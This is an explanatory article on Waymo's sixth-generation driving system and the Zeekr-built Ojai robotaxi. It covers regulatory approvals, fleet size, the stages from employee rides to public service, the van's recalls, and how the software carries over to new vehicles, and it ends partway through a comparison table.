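# Waymo's sixth-generation Driver and the first driverless rides in the Ojai

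## What Waymo announced in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 Waymo, the self-driving car company that Google's parent Alphabet controls, announced that the sixth generation of its driving system would begin carrying passengers with nobody behind the wheel. The first passengers would be Waymo's employees and their guests, in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and Waymo promised rides to everyone else "soon". They would ride in the Ojai (pronounced "oh-hi"), an electric van that Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds in China. Waymo adds the sensors, computer and software in the United States.

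Satish Jeyachandran, Waymo's vice president of engineering, made the announcement in a post on the company's blog. The post did not include a city, start date or price. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026) lists San Francisco and Los Angeles, while APH Networks' *Waymo Begins Fully Autonomous Operations With 6th-Generation Tech*, a repost of a CNET report, lists the wider Bay Area.

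Reporters also disagreed about whether the driverless rides had started. Waymo wrote in the first sentence of its announcement that it "will begin" fully autonomous operations, but further down that it would "continue providing" trips to employees and guests. Some of these people had probably already been riding with an autonomous specialist, Waymo's term for the trained employee who sits behind the wheel during tests and can take over. InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time* described the driverless employee rides as still to come, while Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* reported that the system was already running without safety drivers. Any delay cannot have been long, because in May Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) stated that employees had been taking driverless trips in the Ojai "for months".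 Public riders followed later in the year, and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* reported that Waymo eventually opened the van to all its customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

### Robotaxis and how they sense the road

Waymo began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project and was renamed in December 2016, when Google spun it out as a separate company under Alphabet. It runs robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves. A rider uses a phone app to choose a destination and pickup point, sees an estimated fare, and gets into a car with no one in the driver's seat. In February 2026 Waymo sold these rides in six American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami.

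Regulators use the term automated driving system, or ADS, for hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, within set conditions, without a human driver. Waymo's ADS is the Waymo Driver, which includes the sensors, computer and software but not the car that carries them. The fifth generation of the Driver has been in service since 2020 on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV. The sixth generation debuted on the Ojai.

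The "set conditions" in that definition are called the operational design domain, or ODD. They are the places, types of road, speeds, weather and hours in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Waymo described its Californian domain in detail in its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed on 28 January with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that licenses paid passenger services. Waymo's cars could then drive themselves on every kind of road from freeways to driveways, at any speed limit, by day or night, in rain and fog, but not when snow or ice had built up widely on the roadway. The same limits applied to the I-PACE and the Ojai. Waymo's app does not let riders in California choose a destination outside the approved territory, and a car that meets conditions outside its domain is supposed to stop safely.

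Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to use the Ojai in its paid driverless service, which it needed in addition to the approval it already held from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The commission granted the request on 14 August in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

The Waymo Driver relies mainly on three kinds of sensor to find its way. Cameras can tell a red light from a green one and read signs, but darkness, glare and dirt on the lens degrade their images. Lidar supplies its own light by firing laser pulses, and it times how long each takes to bounce back. Half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so a pulse that returns after a millionth of a second has hit something about 150 metres away. Measurements taken in all directions form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud.

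Radar works on the same principle with radio waves, which get through rain, fog and snow far better than light does. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo and a receding one lowers it. Waymo uses imaging radar, which has finer resolution than ordinary car radar and can show the position, size and speed of separate objects. Where the sensors' fields of view overlap, one can make up for another that fails or is blocked, which engineers call redundancy. Waymo also fits microphones, mainly to pick up sirens.

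### The four claims

Waymo's first claim was that the new system costs less. It gave several reasons: the system has fewer cameras, Waymo's own chips now do work that used to need separate components, and lidar and radar parts have become cheaper across the industry, partly because carmakers have started putting lidar in consumer cars. Waymo did not say how much the system costs. Electrek's figure of under $20,000 per vehicle for the driving hardware does not appear in the announcement.

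Waymo said the sixth-generation Driver has less than half as many cameras as the fifth, and that the new 17-megapixel cameras outperform the old ones. It also said the new lidar has a longer range and produces a sharper picture, and that the new radar works better in rain and snow.

Waymo's claim about weather was bolder and vaguer. The company wrote that the system's expanded capabilities would let it move into more varied places, "including those with extreme winter weather". The sentence describes what Waymo designed the system to do and where it hopes to operate. It is not evidence that a driverless Ojai has driven in a snowstorm, and the two areas Waymo chose for the first rides almost never have snow on the road.

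Waymo equips its cars at a factory in Mesa, Arizona, near Phoenix, which it runs with the manufacturer Magna. In February it described the factory as beginning to scale "toward a capacity of tens of thousands of units per year". Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025), published nine months earlier, gave the same capacity for when the plant would be fully operational. Neither post gives the number of finished Ojais. According to the February post, volume should be easier this time because carmakers now prepare the base vehicle for Waymo's equipment before it leaves their factories, and Waymo can rearrange the same sensors to suit different models. The next model in line was Hyundai's Ioniq 5.

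### A fleet of cars that Jaguar no longer made

Nearly all the cars then carrying Waymo's customers were I-PACEs. Press reports, including Electrek's and newmobility.news' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware*, put the fleet at about 2,500 vehicles, which looks low. Five days after the announcement, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put it at 3,000. Two months before the announcement, Waymo had to count every vehicle affected by a software recall over how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists 3,067 vehicles capable of driverless operation, all owned by Waymo and using the fifth-generation system. Some of those may have been in depots or in testing on any given day, which could account for part of the difference. InsideEVs reported a fleet of 1,500 that would grow to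 3,500, but those numbers match what Waymo had said in May 2025 and were out of date.

Whatever its exact size, the fleet was near its maximum. In July 2024 Jaguar told Top Gear (2024) that I-PACE production by Magna's Austrian arm in Graz would end that December. Waymo took its last delivery early in 2025. Waymo said it then had more than 1,500 vehicles in service and would equip over 2,000 more I-PACEs through 2026, for a total of more than 3,500. If the recall count is a fair guide, Waymo had already equipped most of them by November 2025. In 2018 Jaguar Land Rover had announced an order for up to 20,000.

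Waymo therefore needed a successor to the I-PACE, whether or not the sensors improved. Without one, it could add a few hundred more I-PACEs but would then have no replacements for those that wore out or crashed.

### Funding and the goal of a million rides

Earlier in February, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round that valued the company at $126 billion, including the new money. The investment firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital led the round, but most of the money seems to have come from Alphabet, Waymo's parent company. Bloomberg reported that Alphabet put in $13 billion, which would leave about $3 billion for all the outside investors together. The valuation is therefore weaker evidence of what outsiders think Waymo is worth than it first appears.

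The money was for expansion. Waymo had provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and was preparing to launch in over 20 more cities, including London and Tokyo. On 11 February, the day before the Ojai announcement, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana told Bloomberg Television that Waymo would pass one million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of 2026. Bloomberg's report of the interview, carried by Claims Journal as *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), put the current level at about 400,000 paid rides a week.

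Other outlets repeated the 400,000, and Waymo itself wrote "more than 400,000" in its funding announcement and "over 400,000" again on 17 February. In its January filing to the California commission, however, Waymo reported more than 450,000 weekly driverless trips for paying members of the public in California, Arizona, Georgia and Texas. Both numbers can be true, since each is a minimum. The one in the filing is more informative because it is higher, even though it is earlier and excludes Florida, where Waymo had just opened in Miami. Waymo's minimums are generally loose. Elsewhere in the same filing it reported over a million rides a month, although 450,000 a week comes to nearly two million.

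If about 3,067 cars gave 450,000 rides a week, each gave around 147, or 21 a day. At that rate, the goal of a million weekly rides would take about 6,800 cars. Using Waymo's rounder public numbers of 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides, it would take 7,500. All the I-PACEs that Waymo would ever have could provide little more than half a million rides a week. The rest had to come from the Ojai and the Ioniq 5, unless each car could give twice as many rides. Growth was slower than Mawakana had forecast. According to Sacra, a research firm, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles on 4 November 2026 and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week, roughly half the goal with eight weeks left in the year.

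How far the sixth-generation Driver can close that gap depends on what several phrases in the announcement mean. "Fully autonomous operations" began with rides for employees and their guests, not a service that anyone could hail. "Lower cost" could refer to the sensors, the finished car or the price of a ride. "Extreme winter weather" might mean falling snow or ice-covered roads, and Waymo's own operating domain in California excluded driverless operation on icy roads. Waymo also presented the new system as the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles, but earlier generations of the Driver, in other vehicles, covered almost all of them, so it is unclear how far their safety record applies to new sensors on a new van. It is also unclear whether the van's Chinese origin matters in law if the Driver is separate from the vehicle, as Waymo maintains. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department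 published a rule restricting Chinese connectivity and self-driving technology in cars, with prohibitions starting in model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware.

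## Driverless rides for employees and the steps to public service

A ride is driverless when nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. Waymo calls such rides "fully autonomous" or "rider-only". A ride with an employee in the back of an Ojai is driverless because the employee is a passenger, but a ride with an employee behind the wheel, ready to take over, is not, even if the employee never touches the controls.

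Waymo's remote team may still help a driverless car that stops in difficulty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such stops in California between July and September 2026, about four for every hundred rides. A driverless car may also have nobody in it, and in the same quarter Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider.

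### Four stages

News reports often run together four stages in the introduction of a new Waymo vehicle.

| Stage | Driver's seat | Passengers | Fare in the Ojai | When the Ojai reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Autonomous specialist | None, or employees and guests | None | Before February 2026 |
| Employee rides | Empty | Employees and guests | None | About February 2026 |
| Early public rides | Empty | Selected members of the public | None | Announced 28 May 2026 |
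| Open service | Empty | Anyone with the app | Yes | 19 August 2026, in three cities |

In July 2026 Waymo had vehicles at or near every stage, from testing to public service. Anyone could pay for a ride in an I-PACE, and selected riders rode free in the Ojai. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), an update of 8 July, the company had also begun testing Hyundai's Ioniq 5 with specialists and would soon start driverless operations for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. A headline that Waymo is "driving autonomously" somewhere could refer to any of these stages.

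Reporters also confuse free rides with paid ones. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* describes how, in August, coverage of Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox gave the impression that California had several paid robotaxi services, when Waymo's was the only one.

The Ojai went from staff rides to open service in about six months, compared with 27 months for Waymo's original service in San Francisco. Waymo began that service with preapproved "trusted testers" in August 2021, gave its staff driverless rides from March 2022 and dropped the waiting list in June 2024, according to a Verge article mirrored on techyes.pages.dev. The comparison is not quite fair, because by 2026 Waymo already knew the streets and ran a paid driverless service on them, so it had to prove only the van and the new generation of the Driver.

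### What was new in February

Waymo announced that driverless operation "will begin" while employee trips "continue", which suggests that employees were already taking rides with a specialist in the driver's seat and that the change was to remove the specialist. The full sentence supports that reading. "As we transition to fully autonomous operations", Waymo wrote, it would continue giving trips to employees and their guests. In its July update, Waymo stated the change explicitly for the four new cities, where its cars would begin driving "without a human specialist behind the wheel".

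Waymo's staff had been riding in driverless I-PACEs for almost four years, but the February rides were the first without a specialist for the sixth-generation Driver. California had approved the van for both driverless testing and deployment the previous November, so Waymo was not waiting for legal permission there. The company itself judged that the new system was ready to operate without a specialist. Its announcement gives neither the test mileage for that system alone nor the number of times specialists had to take over, so outsiders could not use it to check that judgement.

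### California's two permits

A company needs approval from two California agencies before it can charge for driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may drive themselves on public roads. The manufacturer tells the DMV where and in what conditions it designed the vehicles to operate, and the DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The manufacturer must apply again before it makes certain changes, such as adding territory. Waymo has held a deployment permit since September 2021. On 21 November 2025 the DMV amended the permit to include the Ojai and large new parts of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento.

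The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether Waymo may carry passengers and charge fares. It runs pilot programmes, in which companies may not charge fares, and deployment programmes, in which they may. Each kind has a version with a safety driver and a version without. Waymo entered the pilot programme with safety drivers in July 2019 and the driverless deployment programme in August 2023.

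For that last programme the CPUC requires a passenger safety plan. The company has to explain how riders will identify the right car, get in and out safely and reach a human during the trip, and what it will do if, for example, a hostile person approaches the vehicle. These measures must also work for riders with disabilities. If the company later changes its service enough to affect the plan, it must submit a new version. Waymo did so on 28 January 2026 in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which also sets out its Californian operating domain. The new plan covered the Ojai and the added territory, along with smaller changes such as letting riders honk the horn to find their car.

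The California Public Utilities Commission's approval is limited evidence about the Ojai. Its staff checked whether Waymo's plan met the requirements. They did not assess how well the van drives, which state law leaves to the DMV. Waymo had told them that its passenger safety policies were generally the same in the Ojai as in the I-PACE, so they had little about the van to examine.

The staff still took more than six months to approve the letter. Waymo's two previous updates of the plan, in 2024 and 2025, had taken about six and eight weeks. This time the staff suspended the letter for further review, at first until 27 June, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. On 1 May they asked Waymo for more information on how it stopped children from riding alone and how it protected riders during major disruptions to the service. Waymo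 answered two weeks later. The staff pushed the deadline back to 25 September, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026), but approved the letter on 14 August.

Twenty-nine responses supported Waymo, including some from blind people's organisations, cycling coalitions and chambers of commerce. Two opposed it, both from San Diego. The city's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, feared that stalled robotaxis would block streets and trolley tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would damage the taxi trade and that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there at all. Its taxi advisory committee similarly argued that Waymo would threaten jobs, and said that taxis face stricter local rules than their competitors.

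Waymo (2026) replied that the commission had already considered local control and rejected it, for fear of a "patchwork of local regulations". The staff agreed that these were objections to state policy, not grounds for protesting an individual letter. They referred local control to the commission's general rulemaking on autonomous vehicles and road safety to the DMV. This settled the protests on procedural grounds but didn't answer the point about blocked tracks. The staff may have taken that point more seriously than the ruling suggests, since one of their two questions in May was about disruptions.

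The decision records no objection to the Ojai itself. Both protests concerned San Diego, and the staff's questions applied to Waymo's whole service. But Waymo had put the van and the new territory in one letter, so the van had to wait until the other issues were resolved. A separate letter for the Ojai might have been approved sooner, though the staff could have asked the same questions about it.

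### Why the first public rides were free

Waymo did not charge its first public riders in the Ojai. newmobility.news' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* said this was because the CPUC had not yet authorised fares, and that a decision was due by 27 June. That date was actually the staff's deadline to act unless they extended it, which they did. The article's explanation is otherwise correct for California. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) gave the same explanation in July and added that Waymo was still charging for rides in the I-PACE. Suspending the letter did not affect Waymo's existing permissions. Waymo presumably carried its unpaid Ojai riders under its pilot permit, which allows driverless rides without fares.

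Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp gave WIRED a different reason, saying that free rides would help the company "gather rider feedback". WIRED's *Here Comes Ojai, Waymo's New Chinese-Made Robotaxi* (2026) also mentioned the missing Californian permission.

The CPUC cannot be the only reason early Ojai rides were free, because they were also free in Phoenix. The CPUC has no authority in Arizona, and Waymo already charged for I-PACE rides there. ABC15's *Waymo opens next-generation Ojai robotaxis to all riders in the Valley* quotes the company as saying that early riders in Phoenix had been taking free trips "for months".

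So Waymo probably wanted a free trial period anyway, or at least did not want to charge in only one of the three cities. But rider feedback alone probably did not determine how long the period lasted, since Waymo began charging in all three cities on 19 August, five days after the CPUC's decision.

### From a hundred vans to new cities

Waymo announced the first public rides on 28 May. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) lists San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix as the cities. The rides may have started a little later, since Waymo promised them "in the coming weeks" and Ars Technica dates the first pickups to June. Riders could sign up as Trusted Testers, a name Waymo had also used in 2021. Miami Herald's *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* puts the number of vans at around 100. Waymo already had about 3,000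 I-PACEs, so no more than about one in thirty of its vehicles was an Ojai.

By 19 August the number had risen to about 300, according to AutoTechInsight. Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, called this a full rollout. It was in the sense that anyone in the three cities could now get an Ojai, but riders could not yet request one, and most would still have got a Jaguar. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* explains that the app might match a rider with an Ojai if one was nearby, and that Waymo planned to offer a choice later.

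Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public on 1 September. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* reports that Denver and San Diego were the first cities where every Waymo was an Ojai. Tampa got the I-PACE, although an executive in Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) credits all three launches with bringing the "newest vehicle platform" to more riders. These launches were less open than the August one. Tens of thousands of people in each city had already signed up, and Waymo said it would let them in steadily as it worked towards serving everyone.

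The DMV had approved San Diego in November 2025, so Waymo could plan driverless rides for its employees there in July while the CPUC was still reviewing the letter. Public rides began 18 days after the CPUC approved the letter.

In May, Waymo named Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego among the Ojai's next cities. In July, it named Las Vegas as one of four cities about to start driverless rides for employees. The other three opened to the public on 1 September, but Las Vegas did not, and there is no sign that it had by early December.

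The number of Ojais is hard to track after September. Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures, as Herger (2026) complains in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Herger, who writes a blog about self-driving cars, filmed one San Francisco depot on 7 October and reported about 102 Ojais and 98 I-PACEs in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*. It was the first time the vans had been in the majority there. One depot is a poor guide to the national fleet, and Waymo may well concentrate its new vans in a few places. Still, the depot held about as many Ojais as Waymo had launched with in all three cities in May.

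Two weeks later, in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger put the total fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles. Waymo had 3,067 fifth-generation cars at the time of its school-bus recall in late 2025. If nearly all of those were still in use, the fleet included at most about 1,400 Ojais, and probably fewer, because Waymo had planned to equip several hundred more I-PACEs in the meantime.

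Axios cites an estimate by the research firm MoffettNathanson, which tracks shipping data, that Waymo would import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of the year. Imported vans must still go through the factory in Arizona before they can carry anyone, so the number imported exceeds the number in service by an unknown amount.

The gap between where Waymo may operate and where it offers service is even wider. The August decision covers 18 counties and, by Road to Autonomy's estimate, roughly 40,000 square miles. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas across five places, two of them outside California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But in November, after a Californian ban, it stopped using freeways everywhere. It had previously used them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses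 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### What employee riders can and cannot find out

Waymo already has specialists, simulation and millions of paying customers in older cars, so it is reasonable to ask what the employee stage is for.

Part of the answer is in Waymo's January filing. Specialists may take over whenever they see fit, and Waymo told the regulators that they are more likely to do so in atypical traffic. This is sensible, but once a specialist has taken the wheel, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation, but then the other drivers and pedestrians behave as a model predicts, and the model is likely to be least reliable in those unusual situations. With the driver's seat empty, the car has to deal with the situation by waiting, finding a way round, stopping somewhere safe or getting help from the remote team.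 Waymo then learns whether the whole arrangement works, including the remote team.

Waymo could learn all of that from an empty Ojai. Carrying employees also tests the rest of the trip, because they have to find the van, work out its sliding doors, stow their luggage, understand the screens and call for help if the van stops in an awkward place. Much of the Ojai's cabin was new, and a specialist sitting in front would have dealt with many small problems before anyone recorded them. Employees can also describe a fault precisely and know whom to tell.

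Employees are much less useful as a sample of the public. Their salaries may well affect how harshly they judge the van, though not how it drives. They also know roughly what the van is doing when it hesitates, which a first-time rider does not. They are unlikely to ride drunk late at night, and none of them is a child travelling alone, which is one of the two things the CPUC's staff asked about in May. Guests widened the group a little, and the selected riders who followed in the summer widened it more, although people who volunteer to test a robotaxi probably like robotaxis. Neither the employees nor the selected riders paid, so their rides could not show whether customers would choose the Ojai at the normal fare.

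There were also too few employee rides to show much about crashes. Suppose Waymo had 100 Ojais carrying employees from mid-February to late May, each driving 150 miles a day. They would have covered about 1.5 million miles, which is a generous estimate because Waymo had 100 only at the end. Hubbard gives Waymo's collision rate in California as 6.0 per million miles, counting even the slightest contact. At that rate the vans would have had about nine collisions, but chance could easily have produced four or fifteen. Waymo might not have noticed if the new system was half as safe as the old one, or twice as safe. Injuries are rarer still, so the employee stage could have exposed a major fault but not a moderate difference in safety.

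The weather also limited what employees could discover, since their first driverless rides were in mild parts of California. Their driverless rides in Denver before the public launch did not fill this gap because they all took place in summer. On 8 July, Waymo was still preparing to remove the specialists there, and it admitted the public on 1 September.

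## The Driver and the vehicle it is fitted to

In February Waymo described itself as "building a Driver and not a vehicle". It develops one driving system and intends to adapt it to different vehicles. If that works, Waymo can buy vehicles from any willing carmaker and keep its software and experience when a model goes out of production, as the I-PACE did.

Waymo's history is a weaker test of this idea than it first appears, because the car and the hardware changed together with each generation. Outsiders could not tell which of them had made the work quick or slow. The fourth generation of the Driver carried the public in the Chrysler Pacifica, a hybrid minivan that Waymo retired in 2023. The fifth used the I-PACE, and up to early December 2026 the sixth had carried the public only in the Ojai. With Hyundai's Ioniq 5, the sixth should become the first generation to carry passengers in two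 models.

### What the carmaker has to supply

The Driver consists of sensors, a computer and software. Everything else belongs to the car, including the body, seats, airbags, motor, battery, brakes and steering. The software uses the sensor data to identify what is around the car and predict how those things will move. It then chooses a path and sends the car electronic requests to steer, speed up or brake. The car's electronics carry out these requests and send back data such as wheel speed.

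An ordinary car can't safely operate without a driver, because it relies on a human as its backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort, and if the brakes lose their assistance, the driver can press harder. A driverless car therefore needs a second way to brake and a second way to steer, both under the computer's control, and a power supply separated enough that one electrical fault cannot disable everything.

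The sensors and computer also need electricity, cooling and firm mounting points. A lidar that tilts sideways by one degree will misplace an object 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres, or nearly half the width of a traffic lane. The doors matter too, because a driverless taxi has no driver to get out and shut one that a passenger has left open.

Waymo (2024) listed "redundant hardware and power doors" among the changes Hyundai would make to the Ioniq 5 when the two companies announced their partnership in October 2024. Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, says the redundant hardware includes steering and braking. Hyundai calls its business of making such cars a "foundry", the word for a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The business offers vehicles suited to Level 4 automation, in which the system needs no human driver within its operational design domain.

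NHTSA's recall numbers happen to follow the same division. Zeekr reports defects in the van, and those recall numbers contain a V for vehicle. Waymo reports defects in the Driver, and those contain an E for equipment, as in 25E084, its school-bus recall.

### The Ojai as a machine

Waymo and Geely announced the project on 28 December 2021. Geely's engineering centre in Gothenburg, Sweden, developed the van, and photographers took pictures of a prototype during winter testing there in March 2022. Zeekr showed the design in November 2022 as a concept car, the M-Vision, and series production began in China on 16 December 2024.

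Base vehicles then arrived much faster than Waymo put them into service. Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* cites shipping records showing that more than 3,200 vans had been sent to the United States by August 2026, over 2,600 of them that year. Only about 300 were carrying riders at the start of August, so by then Waymo was not short of vans.

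The Ojai is a van with a flat floor, a low step and sliding doors on both sides. It has no B-pillar, the post that normally stands between a car's front and rear doors, so the opening is unusually wide. It has five seats, two in front and three behind, but passengers may not use the driver's seat, so it carries four, the same number as Waymo's I-PACE SUV.

The production van has a steering wheel, although early publicity for the project promised a cabin without one. The wheel lets an autonomous specialist take over during tests and lets staff move the van by hand. It probably also made federal certification simpler, because several American safety standards are written for cars with a driver and controls.

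*Vehicle Identification Number Deciphering Information for RT vehicles* (Block, 2026), a letter from Zeekr to NHTSA, uses the van's former name and lists a battery-electric car with rear-wheel drive and a 200-kilowatt motor (about 268 horsepower). It classes the body as a hatchback, though almost everyone else calls the Ojai a van. ArenaEV's *Waymo launches first purpose-built robotaxi* lists a 93-kilowatt-hour battery and an 800-volt system, which would allow fast charging. The voltage is doubtful, since Waymo's guidance for emergency crews has described a 400-volt system. There is no official range figure.

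For disabled riders, Waymo lists braille, controls that work with screen readers, and a handle built into the seat for getting in and out. The low step and flat floor should help many people who have trouble walking. Waymo does not mention a ramp or a place to secure a wheelchair in its description of the cabin, so riders who cannot leave their wheelchairs would presumably need a different vehicle.

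### Four recalls of one van

The first series-built van that Zeekr sent to the United States failed all or part of four federal safety standards. Zeekr had built 30 vans for the American market by 8 January 2025, and one of them arrived on 27 January, before the last compliance tests had finished. American law requires carmakers to certify their own vehicles and to report any failure they later find, even if it affects only one car. Zeekr filed four recalls, though some accounts mention three.

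The most serious problem concerned the front passenger's neck. In an angled crash test at 40 kilometres an hour, the unbelted dummy slid towards the right-hand windscreen pillar, and the strain on its neck exceeded the legal limit. Zeekr's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-068* (2025) describes an interim remedy, a stop in the seat rail that cut the seat's travel from 300 millimetres to 50.

Two more recalls involved airbags. Zeekr's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-066* (2025) describes a curtain airbag that snagged on the interior trim and left part of the rear side window uncovered, so a crash could throw an unbelted passenger out. Zeekr's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-067* (2025) covers a software bug in the front passenger seat's weight sensor that disabled the airbag for that seat.

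The fourth was trivial. Zeekr's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-063* (2025) reports that a warning light flashed for 57 or 58 seconds, instead of the required 60, when the tyre-pressure monitor failed, and that the owner's manual lacked a sentence.

The recalls are poor evidence that the Ojai is unsafe today. Zeekr and its test laboratory found the faults before any customer had a van, and Justia's *ZEEKR RT 2025* dates the repair for the neck problem to 23 February 2025. Zeekr counted all 30 vans in its first curtain-airbag report but reduced the number to one in March. The other 29 were still in China, where Zeekr planned to repair them before shipping.

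Still, Zeekr found some of these problems late, after it had begun series production. All four were faults in the car that better driving software would not have fixed.

### How far the Ojai is "purpose-built"

Bloomberg's description of the Ojai as "designed specifically for robotaxi use" is fair. Waymo and Geely set out in 2021 to make a vehicle for driverless ride-hailing, and the doors, floor and screens suit passengers who come and go all day. Newmobility.news went further, saying Geely had designed it "from scratch".

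"From scratch" is harder to defend. The Ojai uses Geely's SEA-M platform, a set of shared mechanical parts and structures, and is closely related to the Zeekr Mix, a family minivan for the Chinese market that also lacks a B-pillar. But the M-Vision appeared in 2022 and Zeekr did not show the Mix until 2024, so it would be wrong to call the Ojai a converted family car. The two vehicles more likely grew out of the same design work.

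The Ojai is also less specialised than some robotaxis. Amazon's Zoox has no steering wheel or driver's seat, and its passengers face each other. The Ojai has a driver's seat and a full set of controls, even though no driver is present on any public ride. ArenaEV therefore exaggerates in saying that the cabin "focuses entirely on passengers".

Newmobility.news also reports that Waymo engineered the sixth-generation hardware around the Ojai. That would weaken the idea of "a Driver and not a vehicle", because a system designed for one van might fit another car badly. The article gives no details, and Waymo says it can rearrange the sensors for each model. Both accounts can be true if Waymo started with the Ojai but kept the hardware adaptable to other vehicles.

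### Moving the software to new hardware

A new generation of the Driver has new sensors and a new computer, so Waymo hopes to carry over mainly software and data. A neural network that has learned to recognise cyclists from the fifth generation's cameras may do worse with images from fewer, sharper cameras in different positions, and engineers have to retrain it. The software that decides to give a cyclist more room should transfer more easily, because that decision depends on the cyclist's position and speed, whichever camera detected them. In practice, recognition and decision-making are harder to separate, because a single large network may do part of both.

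When Waymo presented the sixth-generation Driver in August 2024, it said it trains its foundation models, the large general networks underlying the driving software, on data from the whole fleet, including cars with older hardware. Waymo said this "drastically reduces the miles needed" for training and validation, but did not give a number.

Old recordings can help even though they weren't made with the new sensors. They show where each car and pedestrian was and how it moved, so engineers can rebuild the scene in simulation and calculate what a different set of sensors would have picked up. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a more powerful tool for this work, the Waymo World Model, which generates realistic camera and lidar data and can turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive. It came too late to contribute much to the first driverless Ojais, but it may well help with later vehicles.

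Waymo then tests the hardware and software together in three settings. On closed courses, staff can stage a dangerous situation and repeat it exactly. Simulation covers far more situations at little cost, but the reliability of its results depends on how faithfully it reproduces the new sensors and how the new vehicle brakes and turns. Testing on public roads, at first with a specialist behind the wheel, exposes the system to situations the engineers did not anticipate. By August 2024, Waymo had tested the new sensors over thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation.

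A safety recall in November 2026 gives some outside evidence that the generations share a great deal. The recall followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the incidents involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Both systems probably had the same weakness because they share software or training data, though it could be a coincidence. If they do share them, one mistake can affect every car, though Waymo can also send a single correction to the whole fleet.

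### Did Waymo get there in half the time?

In the August 2024 post, Waymo said that simulation results suggested it was on track to operate without a human behind the wheel "in about half the time". It did not specify the baseline, but the natural comparison is with the fifth generation, which Waymo put on the road in 2020. Its employees began taking driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022. That took between 15 and 26 months, depending on when in 2020 the count begins, so half the time would be between about 7 and 13 months.

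The sixth generation took almost 18 months from the August 2024 post to the driverless announcement of 12 February 2026. That figure understates the time it took, because the hardware was already on public roads when Waymo made the prediction. By this measure, Waymo missed its target by at least five months and may not have been faster than before.

Counting from 27 January 2025, when the first series-built Ojai arrived, gives a more favorable figure of just over a year, about half of the longest estimate for the fifth generation. This count excludes earlier testing on prototypes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

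The delay does not show that the software transferred badly. Waymo based its prediction on simulation, but the actual date also depended on having finished vans. In its recall reports of March 2025, Zeekr stated that it had built no vans since 8 January. With 30 vans in existence and 29 of them in China, Waymo could hardly have tested a fleet of production vehicles. Waiting for vans may have used up the time it saved on training.

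### The second vehicle

The Ioniq 5 is a better test of portability, because the Driver's generation stays the same and only the car changes. It is an electric crossover that Hyundai already sells to the public and builds in Georgia. Hyundai has to add backup systems and powered doors, and Waymo must place the sensors on a lower body of a different shape. A lidar nearer the ground has less of a view over parked cars, and the bodywork obstructs each camera differently. The software also needs to allow for the new car's size, turning circle and braking.

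| Stage | Ojai | Ioniq 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership announced | December 2021 | October 2024 |
| Tests on public roads | By August 2024 | By November 2025 |
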